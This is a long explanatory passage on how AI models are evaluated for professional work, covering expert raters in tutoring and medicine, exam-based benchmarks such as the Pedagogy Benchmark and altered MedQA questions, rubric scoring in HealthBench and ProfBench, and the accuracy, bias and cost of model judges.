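Two groups of experts can also disagree because they experienced the same work differently. In May 2025 Google's LearnLM team ran a new comparison of AI tutors, reported in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025). The team had 189 educators play learners in 49 scenarios. In each of 1,333 match-ups, an educator talked to two models in turn without knowing which they were. A pool of 206 educators and other teaching experts then read the conversations and made 4,306 assessments, about three per match-up. The models, all now obsolete, were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and ChatGPT-4o, the version then running in the ChatGPT app.

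The reviewers read the conversations in pairs, rated each one on 25 statements about teaching, and then compared the two. Leaving out ties, they judged Gemini the better tutor in 82% of comparisons with GPT-4o, 74% with o3, 71% with Claude and 61% with ChatGPT-4o.

The LearnLM team also asked educators playing students in which conversation they were better able to achieve the learner's goal, and Gemini and ChatGPT-4o tied for first place. Asked which tutor better helped the student achieve that goal, reviewers put Gemini first. One educator said of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was a poor tutor. The team concludes that what students find helpful at the time often differs from good teaching.

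That explanation is plausible, and the same team's 2024 study of LearnLM showed a similar split between role-players and readers. But at least two other explanations are possible. Role-players complained that Gemini was slow, with some waiting several minutes for a reply, while reviewers read finished transcripts and never had to wait. The reviewers had also just rated both conversations on criteria such as whether the tutor avoided giving away answers too quickly. Someone who has spent half an hour thinking about that may well give it more weight when asked who helped the student. Neither group included real pupils, and nobody measured learning, so the study doesn't show which group was right.

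Google was testing its own model, and blinding deals with only part of that problem. Blinding stops raters from favouring Gemini because of its name, but Google had already chosen the scenarios (some of which came from use cases identified by the Gemini product team), the rival models and their settings, and the 25 statements. The statements came from Google's earlier evaluation of LearnLM, whose tutoring abilities it had recently built into Gemini, so Gemini's developers and the reviewers were working from much the same idea of good teaching. Gemini deserved to win if that idea is right, but a company with a different idea might have written different statements and found a different winner.

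Blinding may also have been incomplete, since an educator who held several conversations could have come to recognise Gemini by its long pauses. And, as in the 2024 study, the ranking of the rival models rests on indirect evidence if, as the numbers suggest, Gemini took part in every match-up. (The report gives an average of 6.8 role-players for each pairing in each scenario, and 49 scenarios × 4 rivals × 6.8 comes to 1,333.)

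### Clinicians' preferences and patients' safety

In medicine, the better of two answers may still be dangerous. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether clinicians' preferences are a reliable guide to safety. They used data from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians choose between two unlabelled answers and score each from −2 to +2 on qualities including harmlessness and accuracy. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries recorded 26,804 preferences among the answers of 13 models. The researchers counted any score of −1 or −2 as a clinically meaningful failure.

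GPT-OSS 120B, the model clinicians liked best, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, which came second from last in the preference ranking. A hospital that chose a model from that ranking alone would not see these differences.

However, the models didn't answer the same questions, and Elhassan and colleagues warn against treating their failure rates as a safety ranking. For instance, models that can read images had to interpret heart traces, and about 90% of those responses failed on harmlessness or accuracy. Calculated from the published results for 12 models, the correlation between preference and harmlessness failures is about −0.06, which is practically zero. A chart in the paper gives −0.61, which doesn't match those results. With so few models and such different questions, even a fairly strong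 relation might not show up.

Better evidence comes from 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician chose between two answers and scored both. Clinicians rarely chose the answer they scored lower, doing so in 4.0% of comparisons for harmlessness and 2.1% for accuracy. But the chosen answer scored no higher than the rejected one on harmlessness in 46.0% of comparisons, and on accuracy in 39.0%. Elhassan and colleagues say such votes give no evidence that the chosen answer is safer.

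Most of those votes were between answers with equal scores, so a preference couldn't have shown which was safer. When the scores differed, clinicians chose the less harmful answer about 93% of the time and the more accurate one about 97% of the time. These figures may be too high, since people who have just picked an answer may score it generously. Even so, a doctor's preference seems to be a good guide to which answer that doctor considers safer, though like any comparison, it doesn't show whether either answer is safe.

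Elhassan and colleagues also found that length, clarity and completeness predicted the choices slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did. They call the first three surface features, but completeness is hardly superficial in medicine, where an incomplete answer may leave out a warning sign.

An earlier study suggests that formatting, at least, doesn't decide the rankings. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians, who put their own questions to pairs of models. Adjusting for length, headings, lists, bold text and citations barely changed the ratings (the adjusted and unadjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.96), although the model in first place dropped to third. The clinicians gave written reasons for only 153 of the preferences. About a third of those reasons mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. The clinicians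 didn't score safety separately, so the study can't show whether the detailed answers they liked were also safe.

An overall preference hides similar information in other professions. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall result and was especially strong on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was more accurate. Patwardhan and colleagues also had further experts review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's, all of which counts equally as a loss in a win rate. The experts most often called this work acceptable but weaker. They called it bad or catastrophic in about 29% of ratings, including about 3% where they called it catastrophic.

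### Choosing raters and questions

A tester who wants professional judgements rather than users' preferences needs professionals who know the specific field. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared the realism of simulated patients in 41 scenarios. One of them, a gastroenterologist, marked 22 scenarios as "comparable", most of them outside gastroenterology. When the researchers kept only the 19 scenarios where this physician had a preference, agreement among the three rose sharply. Borgohain and Mariathas found no benefit from physicians grading within their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded. A simple precaution is to offer "outside my field" as a separate answer, so that such cases aren't counted as ties.

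Which model wins can depend on the question the rater is asked. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), a language model compared two models' summaries of 200 hospital stays. It judged separately what the summaries had left out and what they had added, considering material that the patient's record supported. In 102 of the 135 cases with a clear winner on both questions, the two questions had different winners. On overall quality the two models were about even, with 86 wins to 77 and 37 ties. The rater wasn't a person, so this isn't evidence about experts, but it shows how an overall verdict can make two models with opposite strengths look equally good.

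Experts may also agree on one quality and not on another. The three experts who rated answers from a maternal health assistant for *MATRI* (2026) reached a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, of 0.45 on correctness and 0.14 on the quality of communication. If they had given only an overall score, their differences over communication would have obscured their closer agreement on correctness. Facts aren't always easier to agree on, though. On MOOVE, clinicians agreed less about accuracy than about harmlessness.

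Narrow questions usually produce more agreement. According to *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models*, precise yes-or-no questions about answers on diabetes, heart disease and obesity led to higher agreement than rating scales and took about half the time. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians applying specific criteria reached an average kappa of 0.81, but this fell to between 0.48 and 0.69 when they had to judge whether an answer had applied the evidence properly. The drop suggests that choosing questions for the agreement they produce is risky, because experts would also agree almost perfectly on unimportant features, such as whether an answer contains a bulleted list.

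For most purposes, it makes sense to ask experts for one overall preference and separate ratings of the few qualities that could change the decision. Where mistakes can cause harm, one of these ratings should be whether each answer is safe to use, and the tester should report how many answers failed as well as the average score.

If two experts agree on an item, a third can't change the majority, so a third rating is worth paying for only when the first two disagree. At 71% agreement with no ties, this takes 229 ratings per 100 comparisons instead of 300 and gives the same majority verdicts. If each rating costs $100, that saves $7,100. The third expert shouldn't know that the others disagreed.

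It makes sense to check whether the task caused a disagreement before paying for another expert. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. When the information was complete but the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%. Missing information explained only a small part of all disagreement, but adding a patient's age to a scenario costs much less than hiring another doctor.

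For a win rate, the cost calculations showed that money is often better spent on new tasks than on third ratings. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, similarly found in simulations at Google that adding items generally helped more than adding raters when checking a model against the majority verdict, though capturing the whole spread of opinion often took more than ten raters per item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind that advice, found that 1,000 ratings in total could be enough for every dataset tested, on at least one measure. But many of those ratings were of offensive comments and chatbot safety, and they cost far less than a lawyer's opinion of a contract. The total of 1,000 may also be too low. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that allowing for each rater's habits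 across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

Few professional evaluations can afford ten raters per task. A third rating is most useful when each verdict matters by itself, for example when the tester will later use it to check an automated test. Reports of danger need different treatment, because a majority vote can discard a warning that is easy to check. If one doctor in three says that an answer recommends a fatal dose, the tester can look up the dose.

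## Multiple-choice questions from professional exams

The easiest automated test to build is a set of existing exam questions with an official answer key. Turning exam papers into a useful benchmark still takes work, as the Pedagogy Benchmark shows, and some of the choices involved affect what the scores mean.

### From exam papers to a benchmark

Lelièvre and colleagues began with 9,978 questions from the Chilean education ministry's exams for teachers. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to read the scanned exam papers, separate each question from its four options and translate them from Spanish into English. Someone fluent in both languages checked a small sample from each exam paper, and the researchers copied the correct answers by hand from the official keys.

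The ministry reuses questions, and in many years more than 30% of them also appeared in another year's exams. The researchers deleted near-identical copies so that a lucky answer to one question couldn't count several times. An expert in teaching then read every remaining question, removed those that were ambiguous, badly translated, specific to Chile or purely about subject knowledge, and made small corrections to others. Because only one person reviewed the questions, we can't tell how often a second reviewer would have made the same choices.

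Finally, the researchers gave the questions to 36 models and removed about 10% of the questions, which most of the models had got wrong. That left 1,143 questions, 920 on general teaching and 223 on special educational needs.

In a typical question, a teacher reads a fairy tale to a class and asks why one of the characters did something foolish. The model has to identify which reading skill the teacher is checking. The options might be following the order of events, spotting the conflict, describing a minor character, and linking a cause to its effect, which is the correct answer. The model first sees three solved questions from the same subject and must answer with a single letter. Because 24 questions are used as these examples, the scores are based on the other 1,119.

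### The risk in removing questions that models miss

When nearly every model gets a question wrong, the question may be faulty. Lelièvre and colleagues examined the questions they had removed for this reason and found grammatical errors, ambiguous wording and questions with several defensible answers. But some questions may instead require knowledge that nearly every model lacks, and those are the ones a school would most want to keep.

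In *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), twelve models answered 3,076 medical exam questions, and all twelve missed 107 of them. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models chose the same wrong option, which could mean that the answer key is wrong or that the models learned the same mistake from similar training data. The researchers then had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the answer keys, and it judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. A filter that dropped all 107 would therefore have removed 42 questions with no apparent fault. Claude Opus 5.5 may make some of the same mistakes as the other models, in which case more than 42 of the questions would be sound.

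Such a filter also overlooks faulty questions that some models happen to get "right". The same audit found problems with 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. Removing all 125 doubtful questions left the order of the twelve models unchanged, so the filter probably does little harm to a ranking, but it does more harm to the scores. If every question that Lelièvre and colleagues removed had been sound, and the top model had missed them all, its score would have been 80% instead of 89%.

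A better procedure is to give the expert a mix of questions that models answered correctly and questions they missed, without saying which are which, and to remove the faulty questions from both groups.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, scores on the general questions ranged from 28% for Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough for a phone, to 89% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Guessing alone earns 25% with four options, so 28% is close to nothing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4, which means that

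k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

This gives 4% for the weakest model and 85% for the strongest. The 85% is probably too high, because a model that doesn't know the answer can often rule out an option or two.

Scores on the test vary little between runs. Lelièvre and colleagues ran it 20 times on each of eight models, and the standard deviation of a model's score was never more than 0.43 percentage points. Every run used the same questions, however. A different set of 899 similar questions could move a score of 89% by up to about two points either way, so the gap of less than a point between first and second place is weak evidence that the first model is better.

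Lelièvre and colleagues estimate that Chilean teachers would average about 50%, which makes a score of 89% look superhuman. The estimate is weak, as they acknowledge. The ministry doesn't publish results for individual questions, so the researchers gave each question the average score of the exam it came from, using results from more than 25,000 teachers. But the benchmark includes only some of each exam's questions, all translated and some edited. Teachers also take exams only in the subjects they teach, whereas the models answered questions on all the subjects.

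Removing hard questions can't explain the whole gap. Even if teachers had got none of the removed tenth right, the filter would have raised an average of 50% to only 56%. The expert's earlier selection could have had a larger effect, but nobody has measured it. A tester could get a human baseline by asking a few dozen teachers to answer a sample of the final questions.

The *Dataset Card for The Pedagogy Benchmark* describes the project's online leaderboard as frequently updated, so the 2025 ranking is out of date. Newer models do very well on exams of this kind. In *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 36 models and variants on EDU 1.0, a set of 10,012 questions from American, Chinese and Indian exams for teachers. The best model scored 96.5%, and the best that can run on a single accelerator chip scored 92.2%. These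 figures aren't comparable with the Chilean ones because the exams differ and about 11% of the EDU 1.0 questions require a written answer.

Every model in that study did better on general principles of teaching than on questions about teaching a particular subject, and the gap was larger for weaker models. A school that wants a physics tutor should therefore look at the physics questions before the overall score. Li and colleagues point out that in the Chinese exam, a few written answers can account for more than half the marks on a paper. A benchmark that keeps only the multiple-choice questions therefore leaves out much of what the examiners thought was worth testing.

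### The cost of a run

Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about four characters in English. The 223 special-needs questions take up about 266,000 bytes, or roughly 300 tokens each. Each prompt contains three solved examples and the question, so it has about 1,200 tokens, and the 1,119 prompts total about 1.3 million.

Nananukul and Kejriwal recorded what they paid to run models on their medical questions in September 2026. A million tokens, counting both prompts and answers, cost an average of 3 cents with Llama 3.1 8B, $1.79 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $4.03 with MedGemma 27B, a medical model. At those rates, a run of the Pedagogy Benchmark would cost about 4 cents, $2.40 and $5.40 respectively. At $50 an hour, $5.40 would buy less than seven minutes of an expert's time.

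Models that write out their reasoning before they answer cost more to test than the length of the questions suggests. Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per medical question, three times as many as most of the other models. At that rate, a run of the Pedagogy Benchmark would cost about $1 instead of a few cents. Longer tasks and more expensive models increase the cost further. In Vals AI's *SAGE* (2026), which tests how well models grade handwritten maths, a full run cost $69 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $4 with Claude Haiku 5.5, whose score was only 1.5 points lower.

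Runs are cheap enough that a tester can repeat an exam in altered forms to find out what its scores depend on. Six versions of the Pedagogy Benchmark would cost about $32 at MedGemma's price.

### Answer positions and cues in the options

Some models favour or avoid an answer because of its position in the list. To test for this, Lelièvre and colleagues ran the exam four times, first with every correct answer at A, then with every one at B, then C, then D. Some models did worse when the correct answer was at D.

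Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses at the rest, but never guesses D. It scores 60% when the correct answer is always D and about 73% when it is always A, B or C. If the exam uses the four letters equally often, the model averages 70%, the same as one that guesses evenly. If 40% of the correct answers were D, its score would fall to 68%. The correct answers in the Chilean data are spread almost evenly over the four letters, and the models' ordinary scores were very close to their averages over the four versions, so the bias made little difference to the results.

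The four versions can't show whether a model picks an option less often because it is labeled D or because it comes last. Changing the letters while keeping the order would separate the two effects. A tester who only wants to cancel out the bias can more simply shuffle the options several times and average the scores, as *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (2024) did with five random orders.

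Cues in the wording of the options are harder to remove. In the earlier question about adding fractions, the correct option was the only one in which the teacher asked the pupil to compare two numbers. A model could learn that the correct option in teaching exams tends to be the one that makes the pupil think, and choose it without understanding the pupil's mistake. If such cues reliably eliminate two wrong options out of four, a model with no knowledge of the subject will score 50% on average by guessing between the remaining two.

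One check is to show the model the options without the question. If it scores well above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, something other than the question is helping it. The options may contain a cue to the answer, or the model may remember the question. When Nananukul and Kejriwal gave models only the options, the strongest could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions, whether by recalling them or by working them out.

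*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) uses another control, which pairs each question with the options from another question. None of the options fits, so the tester counts how often the model picks the one that was correct for its original question. A model that relies on the question should pick that option no more often than chance. The paper also reports the score of a baseline that, without reading the question, picks whichever option was most often correct in its training data. Any model should beat that baseline comfortably before testers treat its score as evidence of knowledge.

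### General ability or knowledge of teaching

A model may do well on a teaching exam because it is good at exams in general. Across the models that Lelièvre and colleagues tested, scores on the general questions and the special-needs questions had a correlation of 0.94. Knowledge of teaching could explain this correlation, but so could general ability. If two tests have nothing in common except general ability, the correlation between them is the product of each test's correlation with general ability. Two tests that each correlate with general ability at 0.97 would therefore correlate with each other at 0.94, even if neither measured anything specific to teaching.

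Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. *One Capability or Many* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 74.5% of the variation in models' scores across a range of benchmarks. Two typical benchmarks with only that factor in common would correlate at about 0.75. The Chilean figure is higher, but the two sets of questions also share an author, a translator and a format, and the models ranged from tiny to very large, which pushes correlations up. Lelièvre and colleagues say they didn't compare their results with general knowledge tests, so they can't be sure how far they isolated knowledge of teaching.

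One result from the exam suggests that it is not very sensitive to training in tutoring. LearnLM 1.5 Pro, which Google trained for tutoring, scored 77%, one point below the general-purpose GPT-4o, although the experts who read transcripts for Google preferred LearnLM as a tutor.

A direct test would be to give the same models an exam from an unrelated profession, such as law, and compare how well the two exams predict teachers' ratings of the models' tutoring. If the law exam predicts the ratings just as well, the teaching exam is measuring general ability. It could still be useful for ranking models, but a high score would not be evidence that a model knew more about teaching than its general ability would suggest.

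### Altering the questions in medical exams

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions and wrote out their reasoning each time.

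| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The models are all old now, and each drop is uncertain by about ten points because there were only 68 questions. But DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both got 63 questions right on the ordinary exam, and their scores were 25 points apart on the altered one. The two models whose scores fell least were the only two built to reason at length.

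Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same medical reasoning, so a model that reasoned would have kept its score. They take the drops as a sign that models match familiar patterns. That is probably part of the explanation, but the altered task is also harder. In the original, a model only has to see that one option is better than the other three, while in the altered version it must decide that all three are wrong, and a second-best treatment may not look wrong enough to reject. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests that models pick the least incorrect option, which works well as long as the list contains a good one.

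People may have similar trouble. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), which draws parallels between models and human test-takers, found that accuracy fell from about 63% to 28.5% after the same kind of substitution. Extra training brought it back to 57.7%, or about 84% of the loss. If training can undo most of the drop, the models may have had much of the knowledge all along and lacked practice with the format. (They may also have learned simply to choose "none of the above" more often.)

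Bedi and colleagues' altered exam was not given to doctors, so it is unknown how far doctors' scores would have fallen. Giving them the exam as it stands wouldn't answer this, because they would soon notice that the same option is always correct. The radiation oncology study left human candidates out of a similar test for this reason. It would be fairer to make "none of the other answers" correct in about a quarter of the questions and wrong in the rest, and then give the exam to both doctors and models. *None of the Others* (2025), which introduced the technique, also recommends first screening out questions that already contain an option such as "all of the above".

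For newer models, the best evidence comes from removing the answer options. Nananukul and Kejriwal did this with 2,576 questions in September 2026. Twelve models wrote their own answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each one matched the answer key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost at least about 24 points, and the two with special medical training lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points. GPT-5.6 Luna remained the strongest but fell from about 90% to about 66%, judging by its published scores and costs.

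The judge seems to have applied the key accurately. The researchers hired a veterinarian to review 50 of its verdicts, and she or he agreed with 49. But the reviewer was checking answers against the key, and some questions have more than one correct answer once the options are removed. One question asks for "the true statement" about a particular milk tooth, so a model could write a true statement that isn't in the key and be marked wrong. The drop of 31 points therefore overstates how much the models depend on options to find an answer they don't know.

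This problem affects comparisons between models less, since they all faced the same defective questions. Larger models beat smaller ones from the same company by 10.1 points with the answer options and by 13.4 points without them, and the gap widened for all six companies. Multiple-choice scores therefore seem to understate the gap between small and large models, which is a problem for a clinic or school that needs a small model it can run on its own machines.

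The same comparison is possible in education, where *TutorCaseBench* tests 11 models in both formats. It also has a version of the open task that supplies relevant guidance, which helps separate models that lack the knowledge from those that have it but can't apply it.

### What an exam score can decide

None of these alterations tests how a model performs in conversation. *TeachBench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats teaching as a separate ability from answering questions, so it has models teach a simulated student and measures how much the student's exam results improve. In medicine, too, only a study with users can show whether a model that passes the exam helps patients make better decisions.

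Lelièvre and colleagues defend their exam only as a test of knowledge that good tutors, like good teachers, probably need. Teacher licensing systems similarly don't rely on exams alone. Li, Zhang and colleagues cite figures showing that, of 40 economies, nearly half require prospective teachers to pass a written exam, but more than eight in ten require supervised classroom practice.

They also hope the benchmark will help people choose among small, cheap models, especially for schools with poor internet connections. There are dozens of such models, too many for experts to rate, but their exam scores differ enough to tell them apart. In June 2025, models with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), which can run on a good home computer, scored between 46% and 66%. Gemma 3n E4B, which Google designed for phones and laptops, scored 64%. Similarly, on the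 medical benchmark MedQA, small models' scores were spread over 26 points and large models' over only six. For a school that can only run a small model, an exam costing a few cents can rule out some poor choices.

A tester can learn much more from a model's failing an exam than from its passing, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 20 of 100 models are good tutors, and that 19 of those 20 pass the exam, since good tutors usually know the theory. Of the 80 bad tutors, 48 also pass because they know the theory but can't apply it. Only one of the 33 models that fail is a good tutor, so the tester can discard them all at little risk. Of the 67 that pass, 19 are good tutors. Passing therefore raises a model's chance of being a good tutor only from 20% to 28%, which is weak grounds for using it with pupils.

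Before discarding a model, the tester should check that it failed for lack of knowledge. An early version of the Pedagogy Benchmark's marking script unfairly penalized small models for writing "Correct Answer: A" instead of a single letter. Lelièvre and colleagues changed the script to accept such answers and excluded any model that still gave unreadable answers to more than 5% of the questions. Requiring an immediate answer may also lower the scores of models that do better when they can reason first. If a promising model fails, it is worth reading twenty of its answers and rerunning the exam with room to reason, which will usually cost less than a dollar for a small model.

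## Expert-written rubrics and model judges

A multiple-choice exam is cheap to run because an answer key replaces the experts, but the model only has to choose a letter. A rubric can save similar money when the model writes its own answer. Experts list once what a good answer contains, and a model judge checks every new model's answers against that list. Nearly all the experts' pay then falls under F in the cost formula, F + n × m. But the rubric may leave out something important, and the judge may misapply it.

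### Scoring medical advice

The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians. Each criterion describes something that the model's next reply might contain and is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a reply should avoid. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score for a conversation is

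score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

In an invented example, a man writes that his chest has hurt for an hour and asks which painkiller to take. The rubric gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance and 5 for explaining that the pain may come from his heart, and deducts 8 for recommending ibuprofen. A model tells him to call an ambulance and take ibuprofen while he waits. Its reply meets the first and third criteria, so it scores (10 − 8) / (10 + 5) = 2/15, or 13%.

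The same mistake lowers the score much less in a longer rubric. If the rubric offered another 35 points for things like a sympathetic tone and a list of symptoms to watch for, a reply could earn all of them, recommend ibuprofen, and still score (50 − 8) / 50, or 84%. This is another reason to report the number of unsafe replies as well as the average score.

*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) limits this kind of offsetting with a scoring rule. Physicians rated models' second opinions on difficult cases from 0 to 3 on eight criteria. If a report contained an important invented fact, such as a test result, it got 0 for factual accuracy and at most 1 for a diagnosis or treatment plan based on that fact. By contrast, *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a points formula like HealthBench's but raises any negative score for a case to 0, so once a reply's score reaches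 0, further bad advice does not lower it.

A model judge costs far less than a physician. If a physician took a minute per criterion, marking one model against HealthBench's 48,562 criteria would take about 810 hours and cost $162,000 at $200 an hour. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports that one run of HealthBench with a model judge costs up to $300.

To find out whether GPT-4.1 marks as a physician would, OpenAI compared its verdicts with physicians' verdicts on the same replies. The comparison used a statistic called macro-F1, because raw agreement is misleading when most verdicts are the same. For each verdict ("met" or "not met"),

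F1 = 2a / (2a + b)

where a is the number of items on which judge and physician both gave that verdict and b the number on which only one of them did. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. If a physician marks 80 of 100 criteria as met, a useless judge that marks all 100 as met agrees with the physician 80% of the time. Its F1 is 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical summaries in Google's search results, repeated OpenAI's check on a random sample of 3,000 physician-graded examples. GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians had a macro-F1 of 0.707, compared with 0.681 for the physicians' agreement with one another. On this evidence, replacing a physician with GPT-4.1 changes the verdicts about as much as replacing the physician with a colleague. But physicians often disagree on these criteria, so matching their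 level of agreement is not a demanding standard.

### Reports in finance, consulting and science

Wang and colleagues, at the chipmaker Nvidia, applied the same method to reports of several pages. They recruited 38 experts in finance, consulting, physics and chemistry, who set 80 tasks of the kind they might give a junior colleague. One task is to write a memo for an investment bank on how an international vaccination programme raised money on the capital markets, and whether other causes could do the same.

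The expert who set each task also wrote 15 to 60 criteria for it, such as whether a memo states that breaching a fund's liquidity policy could harm the fund's credit rating. Reviewers asked for improvements to 41% of the criteria. The experts then marked reports by three models (OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1) against every criterion, giving 7,347 yes-or-no verdicts in all. Each task took 10 to 20 hours. At $100 an hour, the 80 tasks would cost between $80,000 and $160,000, not counting the reviewers.

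Wang and colleagues used about half of these verdicts to choose a judge from dozens of models and settings. Each judge saw one report and one criterion, without the original task, and answered yes or no. The researchers wanted a judge that agreed with the experts and treated the three models alike. For each model's reports, they subtracted the share of criteria that the expert marked as met from the share that the judge marked as met. The gap between the largest and smallest of these differences shows how far the judge favours one model over another. The table gives their results for five judges.

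| Judge | Macro-F1 | Excess marks for o3 (points) | For DeepSeek-R1 | For Grok 4 | Gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 67.9% | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 13.8 | $0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.0% | +11.5 | +6.1 | +9.4 | 5.4 | $4.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 | 0.9 | $11.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2% | +3.1 | +2.8 | +2.1 | 1.0 | $41.46 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, mixed settings | 78.7% | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.5 | $0.70 |

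GPT-4.1 scores all three models about five points too high, but the error is nearly the same for each, so its ranking is usable. Llama 3.1 405B agrees with the experts slightly more often, but it would give o3 a false lead of more than five points over DeepSeek-R1.

Wang and colleagues worried mainly about judges favouring their own family of models, but found no simple pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano graded o3, also from OpenAI, most harshly, and Grok 4 was slightly more lenient towards DeepSeek-R1 than towards itself. But o3 did favour its own reports, by one or two points. The researchers dealt with such biases by choosing an even-handed judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, rather than by adjusting scores. They had it reason at length about physics, chemistry and style but only briefly about everything else.

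The real gap is probably larger than 0.5 points, because the researchers chose these settings using the same verdicts they used to measure it. The result also covers only three models from 2025. Testers can't assume that this judge will be as unbiased when it grades a new model from OpenAI.

The ProfBench paper reports that its benchmark costs two to three orders of magnitude less to run than earlier rubric-based tests. Testing o3 on ProfBench costs about $12, compared with $300 for HealthBench, a factor of 25, and $8,000 for PaperBench, which tests whether models can reproduce machine learning research.

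A judge that is often wrong about single criteria can still give a model roughly the right total. The chosen judge's overall scores for the three models were within 0.7 to 1.3 points of the experts', because wrong verdicts in one direction largely cancelled those in the other. This can't be relied on for much better or worse models, as an invented judge shows. Suppose it misses one in six of the criteria that a report meets, and credits one in four of those it doesn't. If the true share met is x, the judge reports

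(5/6)x + (1/4)(1 − x) = 0.25 + 0.58x

A model that meets 60% of the criteria scores 60%, but one that meets 90% scores 77.5%, and one that meets 30% scores 42.5%. The models are in the right order, but the differences between their scores have shrunk by about two-fifths. Testers can correct for this if they have enough expert verdicts to estimate the two error rates.

### Legal tasks and worked examples

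*Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026) covers seven fields and includes 215 legal tasks, with an average of 18 criteria each. Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted each rubric from the task and an expert's reference answer, then an expert revised the draft and at least one other reviewed it. This saves time, but an expert correcting a draft may be less likely to notice what is missing than one writing a rubric from scratch.

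The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gets more guidance than in ProfBench. Experts first mark GPT-5's answer to a task and explain each verdict. The judge then uses this marked answer as an example when it marks another model's answer to the same task. With such an example, a lawyer can show how strictly to apply a criterion that is hard to define in a sentence, such as "identifies the main litigation risk".

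The main results cover only 245 of the 1,346 tasks because the examples take so much expert work. On these tasks, the judge agreed with experts 52 percentage points more often than it disagreed, which means 76% agreement if there were no ties. *Xpertbench* reports that this was significantly better than judging without an example.

In law, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.5%, ByteDance's own Doubao 2.0 Pro 65.1% and GPT-5.4 64.8%. If the 245 tasks have the same mix of fields as the full set, only about 39 of them are in law, far too few to separate scores this close. A law firm could use these results to rule out the models that scored below 50%, but not to choose among the top three.

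### Judges that compare whole pieces of work

A model judge can also compare two pieces of work and pick the better one, as GDPval's human graders do. Nobody has to write a rubric for this, but the judge has to be able to recognize good work.

OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, based on GPT-5, agrees with a human expert 66% of the time. Two experts agree 71% of the time, which would make each of them right about 82% of the time if their errors are independent. On the same assumption, the probability q that the grader is right is given by

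0.82q + 0.18(1 − q) = 0.66

This gives q ≈ 0.75. The gap between grader and expert is therefore seven points, slightly more than the five points in the raw figures. (GDPval allows ties, so both accuracies are rough.)

If the grader's errors were random, a tester could make up for them with more comparisons. Suppose one model's work is really better 60% of the time. The measured win rate would be about 56% with single experts and about 55% with the grader. Detecting the difference between the models would take about 480 independent comparisons by experts or 780 by the grader, and the grader would still be much cheaper. But, as with human graders, the extra comparisons would have to come from new tasks.

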